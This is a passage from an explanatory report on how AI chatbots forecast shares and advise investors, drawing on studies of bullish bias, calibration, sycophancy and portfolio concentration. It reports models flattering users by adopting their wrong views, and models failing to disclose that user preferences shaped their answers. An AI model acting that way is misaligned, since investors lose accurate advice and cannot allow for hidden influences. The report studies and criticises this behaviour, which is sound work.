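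GPT-4o was nearly right about the risk of a bad month but badly underestimated the chance of a very good one. Its average forecast was too high even though its upper limit was too low. This is a milder fault than the overconfidence researchers have found in people. In an earlier survey that Chen and colleagues cite, chief financial officers gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return, but the return fell inside them only 36% of the time.

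### The same tilt in 2026 models

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models. In each of 396 tasks, they gave a model an S&P 500 company, a starting date between May 2025 and June 2026, and a period of one day to six months. The model could look up prices, technical indicators and news available by the starting date before forecasting the return.

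OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each predicted a gain in 69% of the tasks, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 predicted one in 70%. The shares rose in 51% of them.

GPT-5.6 got the direction right in 78% of the tasks. The figures imply that in about 20 of the 22 wrong calls in every 100, it predicted a gain and a fall followed. It missed hardly any of the rises but predicted gains for about two in five of the falls. That mistake would most hurt an investor who is deciding whether to sell.

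She couldn't expect a 78% hit rate in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. In the final four months, 130 of 412 candidate tasks passed this screen, and every model's score fell when the researchers used all 412. But the screen doesn't explain the models' tilt towards gains, because the evidence supported a fall in about half of the tasks that passed. Guo and colleagues report the tilt only for the screened tasks, so its size on everyday questions is unknown.

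They also count it as a weakness that the models forecast moves that were too small. The typical forecast was about 0.4 times as large as the move that followed. This low ratio is less of a fault than it seems, because most of a share's move is unpredictable. In the example at the start of this section, the best possible forecast is a gain of 1%, but the share typically moves by more than 5% in one direction or the other, so even a perfect forecaster would have a ratio of about 0.2.

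Guo and colleagues trained two smaller models on past forecasting tasks and rewarded them for accuracy. The share of gains among the models' predictions fell from 76% to 55% in one and from 72% to 54% in the other. Training can therefore reduce a model's bullish tilt.

### AI and human replies to the same posts

Investors more often describe an idea to a chatbot in words and ask for its opinion than give it a price series. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025, last revised July 2026) examines replies to such ideas, using posts from 2013 to 2022 in which users of r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, argued for or against a particular share. For 15,206 of these posts, it compares people's replies with those of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model from 2023.

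To measure how bullish a reply was, they gave a language model the post and asked whether the share was more likely to rise or fall in the short run, with A for up and B for down. They recorded the probability the model assigned to A, rather than the letter it chose. They then repeated the question with the reply added and calculated the change in that probability. For instance, if it falls from 0.63 to 0.40, the reply has made the conversation more bearish by 0.23.

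In the main test, the assistant model that wrote the AI replies also did the scoring. Its replies raised the scored probability of a rise by 0.03 on average, while human replies lowered it by 0.23. Most of the paper's headline gap of 0.26 therefore comes from human scepticism. The AI replies left the conversation about as bullish as the poster had made it.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of the posts were bullish, so agreeing with them would make a model look bullish. But a model that only agreed more than people did should have been more bearish than people on the bearish posts, and this one was more bullish on those too. The paper's text puts the gap on bearish posts at 0.13, but its results table gives 0.27. Telling the model that it was a professional investor reduced the overall gap by only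 14%.

An obvious worry is that the model was marking its own work. Balasubramaniam and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with the base model, the version of Mistral-7B before post-training:

| Measure | Scored by the assistant | Scored by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Change from human replies | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Change from the assistant's replies | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Gap between the assistant and people | 0.26 | 0.11 |
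| The same gap with the professional-investor prompt | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Gap between the base model's replies and people's | 0.22 | 0.02 |

With the second scorer, the gap shrinks by more than half and the same human replies change from bearish to bullish. The figure of 0.26 therefore depends as much on the scorer as on the replies. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because both scorers rated the assistant's replies as more bullish than people's, and this held for every group of posts that Balasubramaniam and colleagues examined, whatever the year, company size or number of comments.

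Another problem is that Mistral-7B is old and tiny by current standards. Balasubramaniam and colleagues repeated the test on 2,000 posts with GPT-4o-mini, a later and more capable model, and found a gap of 0.42, including 0.17 on bearish posts. But GPT-4o-mini scored its own replies, so the larger gap doesn't show that it was more bullish than Mistral. The researchers did not test any model from 2026.

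The objection that the forum's users are unusual is harder to answer. People on r/wallstreetbets often mock one another's ideas, and a kinder forum might have produced a smaller gap. The study also did not compare the replies' bullishness with the true chance of a rise, so although the assistant was more bullish than a sceptical crowd, the crowd may have been too bearish. Even so, an investor who takes her idea to a chatbot instead of a forum probably loses some useful criticism.

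### Where the bullishness might come from

Balasubramaniam and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of a reply. It has three parts:

- **Default view (p₀).** The chance of a rise that the assistant would give before reading the user's argument.
- **Responsiveness (τ).** The weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to the user's argument instead of its default view.
- **Categorical expression (γ).** Its tendency to state a view firmly instead of hedging, from 0 for no exaggeration to just below 1.

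If r is how bullish the user's post is, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bullishness of the reply is

m = [(1 − τ)p₀ + τr − γ/2] / (1 − γ)

Suppose the default view is 0.8, the responsiveness is 0.5 and the categorical expression is 0.2. A bearish post scoring 0.3 then gets a reply of 0.56, which is mildly bullish. A very bullish post scoring 0.9 gets a reply of 0.94, which is even more bullish than the post.

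If γ were zero, the replies would be 0.55 and 0.85, so the assistant would tone down the very bullish post. A bullish default can explain why replies to bearish posts are too bullish, but making a very bullish post sound even better also requires firm language. There is some direct evidence of firmer language, as words such as "clearly" and "definitely" appeared about three times as often in the assistant's replies as in the base model's.

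The formula organises the results but doesn't describe what happens inside the network. It shows why asking a chatbot to be less agreeable may not help. Lowering the responsiveness moves the reply towards the default view, so if that view is bullish, someone with a bearish idea gets a more bullish answer.

Post-training might cause the bullish default, the firm language or both, since the assistant's replies were more bullish than the base model's under either scorer. But the share of the gap between the assistant and people that post-training accounts for depends heavily on the scorer. In the table above, it is about four-fifths with the base model as scorer and about a sixth with the assistant as scorer.

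Evidence from other models suggests that post-training does not always have the same effect. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models from eight developers on 60 situations from business, health, policy and everyday life, such as whether a student would pass an exam. None involved share prices. It asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure in each situation. Its index adds the two percentages and subtracts 100.

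Cho and Koshiyama call a positive index optimism and a negative one pessimism. Fourteen models had a positive index, from 4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 scored 10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative index.

Those labels are misleading, because the index measures whether a model's two answers contradict each other, not how optimistic the model is. Swapping the answers doesn't change the score, so a model that gives a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure scores +15, as does one that gives 45% to success and 70% to failure. A model that gives an even bet an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure is plainly optimistic, but it scores zero. A positive score means that the model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave averages above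 50% to both success and failure.

An investor who asks a chatbot for the chance that a share will rise may get a higher figure than one who asks for the chance that it will fall and subtracts the answer from 100. Investors can check for this by asking both questions in separate chats. Cho and Koshiyama also found that the contradiction disappeared when the question stated how often such events happen, so it may help to tell the chatbot how often shares have risen over similar periods.

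They then compared base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the index by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models. These findings don't contradict the Mistral result, because the two studies measure different things, but they are a good reason not to assume that post-training makes every chatbot more bullish.

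The kind of question also matters, because a chatbot that gives a high probability of success may still hedge when someone asks what to do. In a small pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. For six of the seven, the two ratings added up to less than 100. They describe this as caution, but it means the models were lukewarm about both choices.

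### How sure the models are

Models look poorly calibrated on questions about shares in the few tests available. In the Forcerank experiment, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o how confident it was in each ranking. Its confidence averaged 73%, and taking that confidence into account did not make its forecasts more accurate.

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which read text as a chatbot does but return probabilities instead of sentences. In a test covering January to July 2026, they gave the models news about S&P 500 companies and asked how the shares would perform and whether the market had reacted too much or too little. The models' probabilities overstated their accuracy, although developers of such models describe the probabilities as calibrated. Share prices that the models judged to have moved too little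 did not catch up afterwards. Retail investors don't use these products directly, however, and a chatbot might do better or worse.

Outside finance, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven model versions on football match forecasts and found no consistent bias in their probabilities, at least when averaged across the models. The models' favoured outcome also happened more often when they were more confident, rising from 49.8% of the matches where they were least confident to 73.1% of those where they were most confident.

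The difference between football and shares may lie in what the model has to predict. A stronger team usually wins, so a model that recognises a strong team has good reason to be confident. But a stronger company's shares do not usually perform better, because their price already reflects its strength. A model that is confident in a share because the company is good has judged the company's quality instead of the share's prospects.

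Calibration on ordinary factual questions differs widely between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit in which models from six developers answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most ratings were between 90 and 100. Within that range, OpenAI's models averaged about 98% confidence but were right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's were close to calibrated in the easier version of the test and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

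More accurate models are not always better at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones. On a score that rewards both accuracy and calibration, two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting that they were guessing.

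A model's verdict on a share can rest on factual errors that the model states confidently. In the Spanish test by Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, some recommendations relied on outdated or invented information.

### What this does to the person asking

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, studied how a model's confidence affects people who read its answers, using yes-or-no reasoning questions rather than questions about investing. The five models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. People who answered the questions alone were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

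In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then change their own. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw how confident the model was.

People who had been unsure at the start accounted for nearly all of this, gaining the most accuracy but also becoming the most overconfident. Those who were already confident hardly changed. When the model's stated confidence was lower, at 80% to 90%, its answers made people more confident but no more accurate.

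Overconfidence doesn't affect a quiz score if the answer is right, but an investor also has to decide how much money to put in. Sun and colleagues show mathematically that overconfidence can then do more harm than the extra accuracy does good. The share at the start of this section has a 55% chance of a gain. If a chatbot's tone persuades an investor that the chance is 75%, and she is right about the volatility, she is acting as if the expected return were 5.4% a month instead of 1%. No share has an expected return that high, but if one did, she might sensibly put a large part of her savings into it.

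In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding the model's confidence to its answer made people significantly more overconfident but not significantly more accurate. The probabilities a chatbot gives for its verdicts are likely to help an investor only if someone has first checked them against a long record of results. The newest models in the experiment date from 2024, and nobody knows yet whether people respond the same way to the better-calibrated models of 2026.

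## What besides the evidence changes a model's verdict on a share?

Even when the facts about a company stay the same, a model's verdict on its shares can change because of the user's opinion, an analyst's rating, the model's own bias towards some kinds of share, or a picture unrelated to investing. Newer models are much less affected than older ones by some of these influences, but not all of them.

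### The user's opinion

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used questions about company filings, such as how long Amazon took to pay its suppliers in 2017. Unlike verdicts on shares, these questions have definite answers, so the researchers could count how often an opinion led a model to a wrong answer.

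In one test, researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and proposed a different, incorrect one. In another, they added to the original prompt a description of a user whose preferences or past views conflicted with the right answer. The table shows how often the models were right on FinanceBench, a set of questions supplied with the relevant extracts from filings.

| Model | Question alone | User proposes a wrong answer | Prompt contains conflicting preferences |
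|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 45% | 45% or 62% (the paper gives both) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Average of all eight models | 84% | 71% | About 40% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that contradiction does low to modest harm to accuracy and that preferences do much more. That is true of GPT-5.2 but not of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost nearly half its accuracy when the user contradicted it. The difference between the two effects was also smaller on a harder test, in which the models had to find the filings themselves. Average accuracy on that test fell from 52% to 37% with contradiction and to 32% with preferences, though preferences did not affect Opus 4.5.

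The paper does not test why preferences usually did more damage, but timing is a likely reason. A preference is there from the start and can shape how the model works out its answer, while a contradiction comes after the answer and without an argument. An earlier study by Fanous and colleagues, cited in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), found that models agreed more often with a view in the original question than with an objection raised afterwards.

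Some of the preferences also looked like instructions. According to the prompt in the Amazon example, the user's team calculates the figure with its own simplified formula. The test counts a model that used this formula as wrong, though a human assistant might reasonably have used it too. Another description only applies pressure, which shouldn't change the calculation. In it, the user has reported AI assistants for putting the annual sales growth of Palantir, a software company, above 18%, and can reject AI tools for the whole team.

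These results are close to a worst case, because the language model that wrote each description was shown the right answer and told to sway the assistant. Harmless personal details, such as a liking for short answers, left average accuracy at 83%. When a second model first tried to remove the biased preferences, accuracy recovered to about 65%.

The models rarely disclosed the influence. When GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer on FinanceBench after reading the preferences, it failed to acknowledge their effect 76% of the time. An investor can allow for such an influence, such as the use of her own formula, only if she knows about it.

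### When agreeing is reasonable

A model that changes its verdict after hearing from the user is not always being sycophantic. If she mentions that the company lost its largest customer this morning, the model should become more bearish. Even a bare opinion can be weak evidence, if people who hold it are right more often than chance. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds of a rise = old odds × (chance of hearing this opinion before a rise ÷ chance of hearing it before a fall)

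Suppose a model gives a share a 55% chance of rising, and the user says she is bullish. If 70% of users like her are bullish before a rise and 60% before a fall, her opinion raises the odds of a rise from 1.22 (55:45) to 1.43, or a 59% chance. If the model raises its estimate to 75%, her opinion justifies only four of the 20 added percentage points. If such users are equally likely to be bullish before rises and falls, her opinion gives the model no reason to change its estimate.

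*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from a model's ordinary response to an opinion, without needing to know the right answer. It presents the model with the same opinion twice, attributed first to a third person and then to the user. Any extra shift in the model's answer when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

All six models in the reported results shifted their probabilities more when an opinion came from the user than when it came from a third person. From a starting probability of 50%, the extra shift works out at about 2 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.2, it was 26 points, or 9 when the researchers asked each question five times. GPT-4o-mini shifted about 8 points for a third person's opinion, so most of its shift would have happened whoever held the opinion. The questions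 were about conversations, morals and customs rather than shares, and most of the models were small. But the method would also work for shares, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### An analyst's rating

Chatbots that search the web, and brokerage assistants that draw on licensed research, often read professional opinions before answering. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how closely models follow such opinions, using 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance. Each several-page report opens with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. The models read a report and gave their own rating. Hu and Zhao repeated the test with the opening sentence removed, and again with a false rating in its place.

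GPT-5 agreed with the analyst on 94.6% of the original reports and 87.4% of those with the rating removed. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement fell from 90.6% to 79.5%. The remaining agreement is less impressive than it looks, because analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 0.3% bearish, so a model that always said "bullish" would have matched them 72% of the time. The analyst's argument also remains in each report after the sentence giving the rating is deleted.

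The false ratings are more revealing because they contradict the pages that follow. GPT-5 adopted the false rating in 33.5% of cases. Without a rating, its verdict had differed from the analyst's in only 12.6% of cases, so one false sentence changed its verdict on at least a fifth of the reports. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the false rating in 36% of cases and GPT-4 in 49%. Across all 19 models in the results, the rate ranged from 11% to 60%. The average was 38%, although the paper's text gives an average of about 30%. Larger models were not reliably less likely to follow the false rating.

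The analysts' ratings did not predict returns here, so following them made little sense. Hu and Zhao ranked the companies by their returns over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for the market's movement, and labelled the top 30% bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the rest neutral. The analysts were right 33% of the time, the same as random guessing among three answers. GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the rating and 33.6% without it.

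Hu and Zhao also tried deleting every sentence that contained strongly opinionated words. Most models then scored slightly higher than the analysts, and the best reached 37.7%. Rating every share neutral would have scored 40%, so the result is poor evidence that models can pick shares without a stated rating, although Hu and Zhao present it as models exceeding human performance. The experiment is still good evidence that a stated rating sways models.

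### The model's own leanings

Even when other people's opinions are removed, what a model absorbed about a company in training can still affect its verdict. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for such leanings, using 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented arguments for buying each share, all predicting a 5% rise, and arguments for selling it, all predicting a 5% fall. The six models then read equal numbers of both in random order and had to answer "buy" or "sell", ten times for each share.

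The researchers scored how one-sided the answers were:

score = |number of buys − number of sells| ÷ 10

The score ignores direction, so nine buys and one sell give 0.8, as do one buy and nine sells. A model that chose buy or sell at random with equal odds would average about 0.25 rather than 0, because ten such choices usually don't split evenly.

Llama 4 Scout's average score was between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the industry, so it nearly always gave the same verdict on a share even though the arguments for and against it were balanced. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as one-sided. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above what coin flips would score. The industry with the most one-sided answers differed between models. It was energy for Llama, technology for DeepSeek and utilities for Qwen3.

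Lee and colleagues also report that most of the models prefer large companies, though the score measures how fixed a model's verdicts are, not whether they are bullish. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest, and three other models showed a smaller but statistically significant difference. They attribute this to training data containing more text about well-known companies, which would produce firmer views in either direction.

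In the test of investment style, all six models favoured the contrarian argument, that a recent trend will reverse, more often than the momentum argument, that it will continue. The difference was statistically significant for four of them. The researchers used each argument equally often as the case for buying. The result seems to conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4o predicts that shares which have recently done well will keep doing well. But their test used columns of past returns and this one used written arguments. A model may extrapolate from numbers and still favour a written argument against doing so.

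Lee and colleagues tested how easily the models' verdicts changed by adding opposing evidence. When a model was given only opposing arguments, it nearly always changed its verdict. When it was given two arguments for its view and three against, it changed far less often, and the models with the strongest leanings changed least. In the test of investment styles, most models changed their verdict less than 60% of the time even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% move and an equal number on the model's side predicted 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest preference between the two styles, changed its verdict most readily.

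A model may be right to hold on to its view, because it may know something true about a company that outweighs a few invented arguments. But an investor can't see this knowledge or tell how old it is. DeepSeek-V3 was highly confident even when the arguments were evenly balanced, so its confidence didn't reflect the evidence in front of it. The researchers warn that their test suits reasoning models poorly, since these can simply add up the predicted gains and losses. Current chatbots may therefore do better on it even if their leanings are no weaker.

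### Unrelated pictures

The influences so far at least concern the company. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested whether something irrelevant could change a model's choice. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. A good stock had a three-in-four chance of gaining $10, and a bad one had a one-in-four chance. The models weren't told which kind they had, but they were shown the stock's result after each of six rounds.

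If p is the chance that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This beats the bond's $3 only when p is above 80%. By Bayes' rule, p is 75% after one gain and 90% after two gains in a row, so a model that maximizes expected payoff should buy the stock after the second gain but not after the first.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model one of 691 pictures and asked what past events it brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Ten volunteers had rated how pleasant each picture was, and Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by rating.

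In the 4,000 choices made from the second round onwards, each step up to a more pleasant group of pictures raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng multiplies this by ten to get the headline effect of 16.8 points, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, which gives about 15. The pictures changed the models' choices but barely moved their estimates of p, which stayed close to the correct figures. Pictures of sport had nearly as much effect as pictures about financial markets.

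The effect was much smaller in the newer generation of models, at about 3 points on Zheng's scale for the GPT-5 family compared with about 24 for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Even when Zheng showed no pictures, the models chose the stock more often than their own estimates justified, so irrelevant context explains only part of the gap between their estimates and their choices.

Zheng proposes that pictures affect a model's choice through what the paper calls contextual retrieval. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, including its own. If a picture of a cheering investor leads it to write a recollection of past market gains, that recollection is still in the conversation when it chooses. Zheng compared cases in which the same picture had produced different recollections, and found that the models chose the stock more often after writing a more cheerful one. This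 suggests the mechanism is right but does not prove it, because something else in the conversation could have affected both the recollection and the choice. For unpleasant pictures alone, the link was not statistically significant.

Zheng found a similar effect after training copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on reviews from happy diners chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on reviews from unhappy ones. With invented financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. In all these experiments, the models were choosing for themselves, for imaginary rewards, so the effect on advice to someone else could be larger or smaller.

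### Assistants that remember past chats

A memory feature saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to new ones. If Zheng's explanation is right, a gloomy exchange about a lost job could make a later answer about a share more cautious, even if the user never mentions the job again. Zheng did not test this, and the small effect in the GPT-5 family suggests any such influence may be minor in recent models.

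The evidence that remembered opinions matter is stronger. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students and used them to build memory profiles. They then asked five models for personal advice, none of it about money, with and without the profile, and measured how often the answers took the user's side. The profiles increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.1.

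Zhao and colleagues tested finance questions in which a memory lookup returned conflicting preferences. Average accuracy on FinanceBench was about 51%, higher than when the preferences were in the prompt but far below the original 84%. On the harder test, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models acknowledged the preferences' influence in 2% or fewer of their answers.

A model's verdict also depends on how a product presents the investor's outlook to it. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) used 3,575 company filings to compare two ways of giving 12 models the same outlook. When the assistant was given the outlook as its own role, such as a short seller, its supposedly neutral score of the evidence shifted. When the outlook appeared as a note about the user, here one who wants protection against losses, the shift was typically 73% smaller. An investor who wants a balanced reading is therefore better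 off describing herself to the chatbot than asking it to play someone who shares her outlook.

### One company, two owners

The following pair of prompts is an illustration, not an experiment, and Northmill is an invented company.

- **A hopeful owner.** "I own 200 shares of Northmill, which I bought at $50. They're now at $40. Sales rose 6% last year and profit fell 8%. An analyst I follow rates it a buy, and I think the market has overreacted. How high could it go once people notice?"
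- **A worried owner.** "I own 200 shares of Northmill, which I bought at $50. They're now at $40. Sales rose 6% last year and profit fell 8%. A friend at a bank says to sell, and I think something is badly wrong. How much further could it fall?"

Both owners give the same facts about the company, so a model should estimate the same chance of a rise for both, apart from a small adjustment for the analyst's and the friend's views. Neither owner gives a reason for her opinion, so the model should give that opinion very little weight.

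The last sentence of each prompt may do the most harm, because it assumes which way the share will move and asks only how far. *FramingQA* (2026), a set of test questions that covers finance, treats this as a separate problem from sycophancy, because the model may reason from the assumption in the question even without any pressure to agree. Wording can also slant a neutral fact. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) uses prompts that describe the same investment as having either a 60% chance of a good result or a 40% chance of not having one.

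Either owner could give the model only the facts, without opinions, and ask for the best case for and against holding the shares at $40. Any bias the model already has about Northmill would still affect both owners' answers equally, so matching verdicts would not prove that the model was neutral. The owners may also need different advice if their risk capacity differs.

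## What portfolios do chatbots recommend?

The portfolio a chatbot recommends depends heavily on what the investor asks it to choose between. Chatbots tend to name a few large American technology companies when researchers ask them to pick shares. If people ask how to divide savings between shares and safer assets, they mostly suggest broad funds, and some recommend less risk than a human adviser would. Researchers have therefore called chatbot portfolios both too risky and too cautious.

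A portfolio can be both too risky and too cautious. Suppose an investor with $20,000 keeps $12,000 in a savings account and splits the other $8,000 equally between three technology shares. If each share has a volatility of 40% and any two have a correlation of 0.25, the three together have a volatility of about 28%. The savings account hardly varies and shares make up only 40% of the portfolio, so the whole portfolio has a volatility of about 11%. Putting the $8,000 in a fund holding hundreds of such shares would reduce this to 8% for the same expected return, so her choice of shares is too risky. But if she is 30 and saving for retirement, $12,000 may also be far too much to leave in a savings account.

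### Which shares and funds the models name

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000. Each prompt gave the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and one of three attitudes to risk, and asked for a table with the name, ticker symbol and amount of each investment. They gave each chatbot all nine versions of the prompt ten times, which produced 270 portfolios, and compared the portfolios with a Vanguard fund that holds shares worldwide.

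| Risk | How they measured it | Chatbots | World fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration by country | Weight of US shares | Over 93% | 59% |
| Concentration by sector | Weight of the largest sectors | Over 5% more in technology and 8% more in consumer cyclicals, such as carmakers | – |
| Trend chasing | Weight of the three most traded shares of the past three months | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Active investment | Weight of single shares and actively managed funds | Over 51% | 0% |
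| Cost | Yearly fund charges | Significantly higher | 0.07% |

Not all of these differences make a portfolio more likely to lose money. For cautious investors, Copilot put over 46% of the money into government bond funds. The researchers' method counted this as higher sector concentration, although it would usually make the portfolio safer. The US weighting is also hard to interpret because the prompt was in English, used dollars and named no country, so the models may have defaulted to an American investor. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) varied the investor's home country across 64 profiles and 32 models, and found signs of home bias, a tendency to favour shares from the investor's own country.

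The active share is the most worrying of the five figures. The prompt didn't ask for individual shares, and the chatbots could have recommended index funds, which also have ticker symbols. When Winder and colleagues repeated the test with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all five risks were again above the benchmark, with even more concentration by sector and higher costs.

For *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) have asked newer models (ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) for portfolios every day since August 2025. One set of prompts requests shares that will beat a market index over a year, and another asks the model to manage an existing portfolio. According to a summary of the paper on the website Altiorem, ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 holdings and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker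 Nvidia. Gemini typically recommended only four or five shares. Semiconductor companies made up 41% of the portfolios on average. The portfolios became even more concentrated as the models continued to manage them, according to a passage that the trade publication ThinkAdvisor quotes from the paper.

Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention is the main influence on which companies chatbots recommend. The recommended companies had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. But they were also about 15 times as large, and large, successful companies attract both news coverage and investors. The association therefore doesn't prove that the coverage caused the recommendations.

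Chatbots recommend some companies almost regardless of what the investor says. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 567,000 answers from seven models from 2023 and 2024, varying the budget, time horizon, risk tolerance, market conditions and type of product. Microsoft was among every model's top three shares by amount recommended, and Apple was in the top two for six of them. GPT-4o named Microsoft in about 83% of its answers about shares. Investors who followed Alibaba's Qwen-Plus exactly would have put 32% of their money into Apple.

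Zhi and colleagues summarise this bias with a Gini index, which is 0 when a model recommends every product equally often and close to 1 when nearly all its recommendations go to one product. The average was 0.94 for the amounts recommended. The index can be high partly because it covers every product a model has ever recommended, even once. A model that recommends ten shares 100 times each scores 0. If it also recommends 90 other shares once each, its choices become slightly more varied, but its score rises to 0.82. The figures for Apple and Microsoft are better evidence of bias, although an index fund also holds more of these two than of a small company.

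Like Lee and colleagues, both Winder and Zhi attribute the models' favourites to the amount of training text about famous companies. Zhi and colleagues also say that developers could one day sell places in the answers, but their data contain no evidence that any have done so.

### What the riskier portfolios earned

Over six months, the portfolios that Carlin and colleagues tracked beat the S&P 500 by 1.75% on average, a statistically significant lead. But their average beta was 1.6, so they tended to gain or lose 16% when the market gained or lost 10%. With that beta, a market return 2.9% above the return on cash would produce the same lead without any skill, because the extra 0.6 of beta multiplied by 2.9% is about 1.75%.

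Carlin and colleagues adjusted for risk differently, comparing each share with a group of companies of similar size, return over the previous year and ratio of accounting value to market value. The models' picks beat those groups by 0.64%, which is not statistically significant. The models had therefore picked the kinds of share that were doing well, but had not clearly picked the better shares of each kind. Less than a year of results can't rule out a small amount of skill, and Carlin and colleagues call their paper a preliminary report.

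Trading costs would have reduced the return further. When the models managed a portfolio day by day, ChatGPT 5.0 replaced about 3% of it each day and Claude 9%. If selling one share and buying another costs 0.1% of the amount involved, Claude's trading would cost about 2.3% of the portfolio a year.

Winder and colleagues followed the chatbots' portfolios for 18 months, from July 2023 to January 2025. Copilot's portfolio had a significantly lower Sharpe ratio than the world fund, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's did not differ measurably from it. Technology shares rose strongly during this period, which should have helped portfolios that favoured them. Fieberg and colleagues are more positive, finding that the portfolios in their study performed about as well as professionally managed benchmarks. But they used historical returns, so look-ahead bias may have inflated the results.

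### The £42,000 cost of caution

Researchers at King's Business School in London compared nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, with 190 professional advisers. Each adviser and model read descriptions of the same ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven ready-made portfolios for each client, ranked from safest (1) to riskiest (7). Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) puts the cost of these safer choices at up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years.

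That figure compares the average adviser with the most cautious model configuration. The advisers' recommendations would turn £100,000 into about £230,700 and the model's into about £189,100. These sums imply steady returns of 4.27% and 3.24% a year, a difference of about one percentage point. An earlier version of the study, Baeckström and Matkovskyy's *Financial advice behavior* (2025), gives nearly the same difference in expected return between adjacent portfolios on the scale, 0.98 to 1.07 points. The £42,000 is therefore roughly the projected shortfall from holding a portfolio one step safer for 20 years, if the assumed returns come true.

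The researchers consider the extra caution poor value because each step down the scale reduces ten-year volatility by only about 0.35 points. That criticism is sensible for a client who won't touch the money for 20 years. Someone who may need it in two years should care more about how far the portfolio could fall in one bad year.

A fee of 1% a year removes almost all of the advisers' advantage. It reduces their result to about £190,300, only £1,200 more than the most cautious model's, and the model's result is higher if the fee is above 1.03%. The calculation assumes that the AI advice is free and leaves out the value of the adviser's other services, such as tax planning.

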